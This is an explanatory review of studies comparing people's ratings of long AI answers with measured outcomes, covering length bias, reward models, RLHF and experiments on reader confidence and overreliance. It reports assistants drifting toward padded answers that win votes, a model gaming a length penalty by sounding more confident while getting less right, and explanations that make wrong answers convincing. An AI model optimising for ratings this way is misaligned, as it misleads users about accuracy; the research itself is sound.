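# Do the longer AI answers people prefer help them more? Ratings compared with measured results

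## How AI answers are rated, and what it means for one to be useful

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text. It can answer the same question briefly or at length, flatly or warmly, and in plain prose or with headings and bullet points. Many questions people ask have no answer key, so the companies that build assistants show people several answers and ask which they like better. They use the replies to rank finished models and train new ones. A *preference rating* is a person's choice between answers, or score for one answer, given on reading it or just after using it. An *outcome measure* records what the person achieved with the answer, such as whether they judged correctly or decided well, how they scored on a test, or how long the job took.

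Answers that get higher ratings are probably often more useful too. But the answers raters prefer also tend to be longer and more polished, and a longer answer takes more time to read and can make the important point harder to find. If raters reward extra length for its own sake, a company that trains on their ratings will get an assistant that people like more but that helps them no more than before, or even less. Finding out whether this happens requires studies that collect both ratings and measures of how much the answers help.

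### From votes to a trained model

Ratings of AI answers come from preference data. Each record holds a question, two answers and a person's choice between them. Some records come from paid annotators and others from the public. The paper *Chatbot Arena* describes the website of that name, where anyone can type a question, get answers from two models and vote for the better one before seeing the models' names. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that interrupts people during a real conversation to show them two replies side by side. They choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

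To turn such choices into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The formula predicts that people will pick B 73% of the time if it leads by one point and 88% of the time if it leads by two. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

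A leaderboard needs only one score per language model, but training needs a score for every answer, including answers no person has rated. Developers therefore build a second network, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers first use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to score the chosen answer in each recorded pair above the rejected one. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the assistant answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the original model. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the recorded pairs without a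 separate reward model.

During RLHF, a model trained on people's votes scores the assistant's answers, and nobody reads most of them. Anything that reliably raises the score will therefore become more common, whether or not it was the reason people voted as they did. The standard procedure also doesn't record what anyone later did with an answer.

### Do longer answers win?

*Length bias* is a tendency of raters or reward models to favour longer answers beyond what their content merits. It is usually hard to identify in real pairs of answers, because the longer one often does contain more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a fairly clear example of an answer that is longer without saying much more. In response to a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer lists the heart, the muscles and stress in 10 words. The padded version makes much the same points in 41 words,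 using "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles.

By 2023 several teams had noticed that answers grew longer after RLHF, and most attributed this to a quirk of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues studied the effect in small models of that period. On a set of general questions, RLHF increased the average answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained on the general questions, 27% on a dialogue set and 53% on a technical one. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting model won 56% of comparisons with the pre-RLHF model on the general questions and 64% on the dialogue set, while ordinary RLHF won 58% and 63%.

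OpenAI models judged those comparisons in place of people, and may themselves have favored longer answers. Length alone did not decide the results, though, since picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of the time on the same two sets.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what a single overall score leaves out. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in both kinds of text, but missed more in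 the assertive ones.

Longer answers still win more often in newer data from much stronger models. In Scale AI's comparisons, where users could also declare a tie, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth in the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports figures for MultiPref, a collection of some 31,000 human judgements. The longer answer won 73% of the time when it had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, a lead of about one point in Bradley–Terry terms.

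Some of such a lead may come from better models writing more, rather than from bias. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula as if they were extra contestants, and found that length had by far the largest effect of the style features. They acknowledged that their analysis was observational and that length might be correlated with quality. In *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) sorted about 98,000 votes by how evenly matched the two models were. Across all the votes, word count was the strongest of 11 surface features. Between models of nearly equal strength, its weight fell by 76%, and paragraphs and bullet points mattered more. A good part of the raw advantage of long answers on that site therefore probably comes from the quality of the models that wrote them. All 11 features together explained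 only about 4% of the variation in votes.

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of quality by deliberately changing the length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practising lawyers. The team had one AI model draft legal work at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, judgement and so on. The lawyers chose the higher-quality draft in 66.9% of comparisons, but that draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. The team then brought 300 of the comparisons back to 12 of the lawyers, keeping the excellent draft unchanged but regenerating the weaker one so that, for example, if it had been 400 words shorter than the excellent draft, it was now about 400 words longer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

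If the new drafts differed from the old ones only in length, then length accounted for about two thirds of the excellent drafts' original lead, with an uncertainty range of roughly 44% to 94%. This assumption may overstate the effect of length, as Yang and colleagues point out, because a model told to write more may also add useful analysis. Even so, a reversal this large among lawyers with a median of ten years' experience is the strongest evidence here that length itself can change an expert's choice.

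Less controlled evidence from medicine raises the same worry. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones. Preference was also associated with lower marks on the safety-critical parts of a scoring sheet. AI models that act as judges also tend to favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among answers to the same medical question ranked by the same AI judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

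The evidence that reward models favor longer answers is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. An older model picked the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the right solution was concise; one picked it 84.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% when it was wordy. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model choosing among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts showed a mild preference for length, picking the longest 30.8% of the time when chance would give 20%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. The size of the length effect depends on the question, the raters and the models being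 compared.

Assistants write too much when a short answer would do. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of 304 prompts that need only a word, a line of code or a brief request for clarification. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each prompt and counted the extra characters that 76 models produced. The tersest model was gpt-3.5-turbo, from 2023, with an average excess of 23 characters across the three types of prompt. GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, averaged 87 and was still among the ten tersest. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, gpt-3.5-turbo gave just the name, while three newer models added diameters and comparisons with Earth. Newer models generally wrote more, but the trend was weak (a correlation of 0.21 with release date). YapBench doesn't measure preference, so it can't show that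 people's votes caused the excess.

One way to discourage long answers is to penalize length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small model by subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers think that, with length penalized, training raised the score through another feature that the reward model happened to favour.

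### A finding that points the other way

In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) report that shorter answers won 57.9% of comparisons in a set of Chatbot Arena votes and longer ones won 42.1%. They take this as a sign that users generally favour concise answers. Other analyses of votes from the same website found the reverse, so the figure needs checking.

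In Bhandarkar and colleagues' data, the first model won 34.9% of comparisons, the second won 34.2%, and 30.9% were ties. A count of winners by length should cover only the 69.1% that had a winner, but they don't state how they handled the ties. If their program marked a comparison "longer" when the longer answer won and "shorter" in every other case, it would have counted all the ties as "shorter". Longer answers would then have won 61% of the decided comparisons (42.1 out of every 69.1), and shorter ones 39%. That would agree well with the other analyses, though it is only an inference from the arithmetic.

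It is also unclear where the votes came from. The paper cites a collection of conversations from April to August 2023, but one of the models that appears most often in the votes is gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released that November. The votes more likely come from a set of over 55,000 conversations that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the Arena, published for a prediction contest. Until someone recounts the votes without the ties, the 57.9% is weak evidence that people generally prefer shorter answers.

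### Four things a study can measure

Nearly all the figures so far show which of two texts someone preferred. Preference is one of four things a researcher might measure, and studies of "helpfulness" often shift from one to another.

When a tenant asks an assistant how to leave a flat before the lease ends, a researcher could evaluate the help in four ways. The first is to show two answers to the tenant, or to a paid rater who isn't trying to leave a flat, and record which one they prefer (*preference between texts*). The second is to ask for a score after the tenant has written to the landlord with the assistant's help (*satisfaction after use*). That score may change once the landlord replies, and a later section compares ratings given before and after the result is known. The third is to ask how well the tenant now understands the lease, or how sure they are about the notice period (*felt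 learning or confidence*), which describes the tenant's state of mind more than the answer. Only the fourth measures the *outcome*, by checking whether the tenant has the notice period right, whether they got out without paying a penalty, and how long it all took.

The first three measures are easy to collect with a click or a questionnaire. Measuring outcomes requires an answer key, a test or a follow-up, and sometimes takes months. Fluent wording and prior expectations can change a rating without changing the result, so ratings are not a reliable substitute for measuring outcomes.

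Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make AI systems give reasons for their recommendations, made this mistake before chat assistants became common. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave its answer and an explanation. For half of the plates, the explanation was four similar plates of known fat content, and people had to draw the conclusion themselves. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, with their fat content.

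In one online experiment, 183 participants only predicted what the AI would decide, a common shortcut in the field, and they trusted and preferred the example plates. In another, participants made the decision themselves with the AI's recommendation, and they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet they caught the AI's mistakes better with the example plates. A designer who followed these participants' preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, and users would have missed more of the AI's mistakes.

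This study used a simulated AI and pictures of food, which is very different from using a chat assistant, and it is weak evidence about which style of explanation works best in general. But Buçinca and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people's higher confidence in their own performance was associated with worse performance. In the other, people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful.

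### An invented example

Raters can prefer the less useful of two answers even when they judge quality perfectly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rater's score is the answer's quality plus 0.3 for every 100 words, because longer answers look more thorough. The user's benefit is the quality minus 0.1 for every 100 words, because reading takes time.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Rater's score | User's benefit |
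|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.9 | 400 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The rater's score is 3.1 for B and 2.3 for A. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2.3 − 3.1)), or about 69% of the time, even though the user would have done better with A.

Adding another 100 words to either answer raises the rater's score unless the addition lowers the quality by 0.3 or more. It raises the user's benefit only if it improves the quality by more than 0.1. A passage whose effect on quality falls between those limits wins votes but leaves the user worse off, and an assistant trained on a reward model that had learned these raters' habits would drift towards writing such passages. A passage that raises the quality by 0.2 is good for both, so even in this example some long answers deserve their votes. Real raters' scores won't rise in a straight line with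 length. In MultiPref and the lawyers' original comparisons, it mattered which answer was longer but hardly by how much.

No one could detect the problem from the votes alone. Raters with no preference for length who found B better by 0.8 would also choose it 69% of the time, and they might be right. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure how well people do a task with each answer.

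## Longer explanations raise readers' confidence: experiments that varied length

Researchers can test how extra length affects readers by showing different people the same AI answer with a longer or shorter explanation and comparing how well they judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more careful experiments of this kind to find out whether people can tell from an assistant's wording alone how likely its answer is to be right.

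When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability that users don't normally see. Answers with a high probability are right more often than the others. Steyvers and colleagues call this probability the model's confidence.

The researchers gave two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, 350 multiple-choice questions each on subjects such as high-school physics and world history. A third model, GPT-4o mini, answered 336 trivia questions. These had no answer options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. They chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

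The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves. One group of 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read altered explanations, which combined three levels of stated certainty with three lengths.

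The researchers varied the certainty by telling the model to write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever its real confidence. They varied the length by setting no limit for the long explanations and asking for as few words as possible in the short ones. The shortest kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

| Model | Long (median words) | Short | Statement only |
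|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

No participant saw the same question twice, and each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions across the group. So, unlike in Chatbot Arena votes, differences in results between the lengths can't be due to better models having written the longer answers.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

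People are well calibrated if the answers they call 80% likely to be correct turn out to be correct about 80% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues measured departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sorted the judgements into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |average confidence in group g − share right in group g|

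Here n_g is the number of judgements in group g and N is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of ten answers, of which six are right, and 50% sure of ten others, of which five are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' calibration error and that of the model's own confidence.

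Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A reader who is 95% sure of every right answer and 90% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's AUC and the readers'.

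The table gives both measures for the models, for readers of the default explanations, and for readers of explanations that expressed about as much certainty as the model had.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
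| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With every model, readers of the default explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was large on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because readers were too confident, but small on the trivia. Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the set in the experiment, and participants couldn't have known that the set was unusually hard.

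### What length did to confidence and judgement

Participants were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one (Bayes factor of 25), and more confident after a short one than after a bare statement (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Researchers usually treat anything above 10 as strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

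The longer explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements of nine words. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference as if it did. Steyvers and colleagues think participants read the explanations shallowly and used length as a sign of accuracy.

But the long explanations usually gave more reasons, so the experiment varied length and reasoning together. Comparing long with short explanations comes closest to testing length alone, since the bare statements contained no reasoning. Some of the long explanations were also odd. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model answered velocity. The long "not sure" explanation began by doubting that answer and ended by arguing that the carts would have the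 same velocity.

Readers were probably poor at telling right answers from wrong ones at every length because the researchers varied the wording so that the stated certainty didn't always match the model's probability. A model might write "I am sure" about an answer it had given a low probability, which would mislead readers who believed it. Long explanations might be more useful when the two match. The finding that longer explanations raised confidence doesn't depend on the mismatch, since each length came with all three levels of certainty.

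### When the wording matched the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the model expressed its real confidence. They reanalyzed the answers of the 179 participants, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above that.

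Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would with new participants. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

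Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. Most didn't know the subject well enough to pick the correct answer themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5, which was itself right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM2, which was right 47% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

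Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask an expert, and a confident reader is less likely to do so. Honest wording may therefore be more useful in practice than it was here, and false confidence from a long explanation may be more harmful, though the experiment didn't test either possibility.

The researchers suggest that default explanations may sound so sure partly because of RLHF, since raters tend to prefer long, detailed ones. They also suggest that the model may commit to an answer and then write text that fits it. They can't distinguish between these two possibilities with their data.

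### Catching a wrong conclusion

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI's conclusion is wrong. The researchers gave 24 professionals, from fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics, 15 questions based on the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each question came with an analysis by GPT-5 and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants said whether the AI's response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it unchanged.

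The responses ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers expected medium-length ones to work best, partly because people in an earlier note-taking experiment by Chen and colleagues preferred more AI help but scored higher on a test after a moderate amount. The results fitted this expectation. The table shows the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
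|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

When the AI was right, most participants agreed with it at every length. When it was wrong, they did best with medium-length responses, but still only about as well as chance. With short and long responses, they showed *overreliance*, accepting the wrong conclusion more than half the time. Some participants noticed the planted errors, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

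A sample of 24 people is too small to establish that medium length is best. They made 168 judgements of wrong responses in total, and the intervals for the three lengths overlap. In a rough calculation from those intervals, treating the estimates as independent, the difference between medium and short responses is statistically significant at the usual threshold, while the difference between medium and long responses falls just short.

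A deeper problem, which more participants wouldn't solve, is that every question appeared at only one length. The researchers sorted the 15 finished responses into thirds by word count instead of writing each response at three lengths. Seven responses were wrong, so at least one of the three groups contained no more than two wrong responses. One or two errors that happened to be easy to spot could have produced the advantage of medium length. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate their difficulty from the effect of length.

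Longer responses also take longer to read. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people missed errors in the long responses because of the amount of information, the time spent on it, or tiredness. They also had no group that worked without AI. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that people often accept a wrong conclusion that comes after sound reasoning, but it offers only weak evidence about the best length.

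*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that, in records of real use, students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor. These records can't show whether length was the cause, because students who were already struggling may have received longer replies.

### Where the effect levels off

*Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) reports two experiments, conducted in Japanese, in which people chose a route and an AI recommended one. In the first, explanations of 100 and 300 characters both raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, and the two lengths did not differ significantly. The second compared explanations of 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than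 with 50, but acceptance did not differ among the three longer versions. Trust ratings did not depend on length.

Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that lengthening explanations beyond 100 characters, or about 50 English words, did not affect whether people accepted the advice. The exact threshold is less certain because they report a difference from the 50-character version only for explanations of 300 characters or more. A levelling off somewhere in this range would fit the results of Steyvers and colleagues fairly well, since their short explanations had 24 to 34 words and their long ones 64 to 115. By the same conversion, 1,000 characters is about 500 words, which is closer to the length of many chat answers than anything the other two teams tested.

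Choosing a route in this experiment was a matter of taste, with no correct answer. Higher acceptance could mean that the explanation helped people see why a route suited them, or that it persuaded them to take one they would otherwise have rejected.

Longer answers may also persuade because they contain more facts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of detail in AI answers shown to 304 participants. Plain answers had one fact and one source, while detailed answers had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The researchers also varied the tone, making it hesitant, neutral or very confident. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, read the AI's answer, and judged again. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's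 view but led fewer of them to switch sides.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, so anyone who moved towards its view became more accurate. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0% across all the kinds of answer. People can therefore benefit from a persuasive answer when it is correct, but this result can't show whether detail helps them tell a correct answer from a wrong one. That skill did not improve with length in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

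Longer answers aren't always more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied assistants that varied in warmth and in how much they tailored their answers to the user. The average length of the answers didn't predict how much they changed people's views. But the researchers didn't vary length independently, and the tailored answers were also longer.

### Did people prefer the longer versions?

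None of these experiments asked people which version of an answer they preferred. Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were in the AI's answers and how accurate their own answers were. Friedman and colleagues measured only accuracy, and Maehigashi and Yamada measured only trust and acceptance. Wu and colleagues measured changes in belief and how much people thought the AI had influenced them. A reader may be more confident in an answer without liking it better, so these results can't be compared directly with the votes and ratings used to train assistants.

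The best evidence on how length alone affects ratings comes from texts written by people. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and padded them by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given by ticking a box. The average review grew from 268 words to 755 without gaining any useful content. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate the quality of one review each, in either its original or its padded version.

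The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version would score higher 64% of the time, counting a tie as half. Senior reviewers, who oversee the others at the conference, also favoured the padded versions. Padding raised scores most on whether the review covered everything it should, even though the padding added nothing new.

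In one respect, this is stronger evidence of length bias than the experiment with lawyers, because Goldberg and colleagues made sure their additions were worthless. Ratings still rose by about 0.1 points for every 100 extra words. They also rose at lengths far beyond the point where acceptance levelled off in the route-choice experiments, perhaps because people expect an expert review to be long and thorough. Each rater saw only one version, so people comparing two AI answers side by side might notice the repetition more easily.

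## Adding explanations, sources and reasoning: effects on readers' decisions

Unlike the padding in the peer reviews, the extra length in AI answers usually adds content, such as reasons for the answer, links to sources, or the steps the model took to reach it. Any of these could help a reader check the answer but could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources, and collected both ratings and measured results for the same answers.

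In one study, researchers first asked 16 people to think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 attempts, and people agreed with it in all but one. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and people still agreed in nine, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Everyone then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 attempts, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

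Participants said that detailed explanations made them trust an answer and that contradictions made them doubt it. Some also asked for sources. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

### Ratings and accuracy for the same answers

For the main experiment, the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered four questions correctly and four wrongly. In each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added a paragraph of explanation, one added three links, and one added both. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT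 why each wrong answer was correct.

Participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it. They also rated how well Theta justified its answer and how much the reply helped them decide.

| Measure | Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants correct | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| | Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
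| Confidence (1–7) | Right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| | Wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Justification rating (1–7) | Right | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| | Wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Help in deciding (1–7) | Right | 2.56 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 6.13 |
| | Wrong | 2.91 | 5.32 | 4.59 | 5.62 |
| Minutes per question | Right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| | Wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

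Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over replies with and without links, agreement rose by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. Participants also rated the justification in explanations without links almost the same when the answer was right (5.52) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no links, 71% of participants wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28% after an answer with one.

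Source links on their own, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Participants also took longer when they had links, especially when Theta was wrong, probably because some found a conflict and stopped to resolve it.

Averaged over right and wrong AI answers, participants' accuracy was 52.6% with links alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. Yet they rated the justification at about 4.2 with links and 5.5 with an explanation. A developer choosing between these two formats by rating would have picked the one that led to more mistakes. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since answers with neither links nor an explanation came last in both accuracy and rating. Answers with both had the highest ratings and an accuracy of 51.5%, close to the best.

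Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, those who opened one were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may click more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. These links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken ones could make a reply look trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

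Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million. Participants agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. With only three such questions, it's hard to rule out that agreement was lower because the questions were easier.

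The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and when Theta gave only an answer, participants found its wrong answers more plausible than its right ones. The very low accuracy in the table is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions, and the comparisons between formats are more informative.

### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

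An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared AI explanations with the search results they were based on. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, checked 20 claims each. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers, and half were true. One group got no help, another got ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third got a short verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs.

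Accuracy rose from 59% to 73% with the paragraphs and to 74% with the explanation, but readers took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only 1.01 with the explanation. If time saved counts, the explanation was clearly more useful on average. These averages don't show how readers did on the 22% of claims where GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong.

| What readers saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
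|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People misled by a wrong explanation would have done better with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted it. The most common reason people caught a mistake was that the explanation contradicted its own verdict, much as in the later experiment by Kim and colleagues.

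Readers shown both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than those shown the paragraphs alone. Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. Seeing both arguments protected readers from the model's wrong verdicts but removed much of the benefit of its right ones, because the model could argue well for a falsehood. For example, when asked to support a claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

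### Showing the model's reasoning

Many newer models write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some companies show users the trace and others show a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a set based on India's engineering entrance exam. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had got four right and four wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

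Each group of 25 saw one format: the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation that another model wrote afterwards in defence of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct | Rated helpful |
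|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

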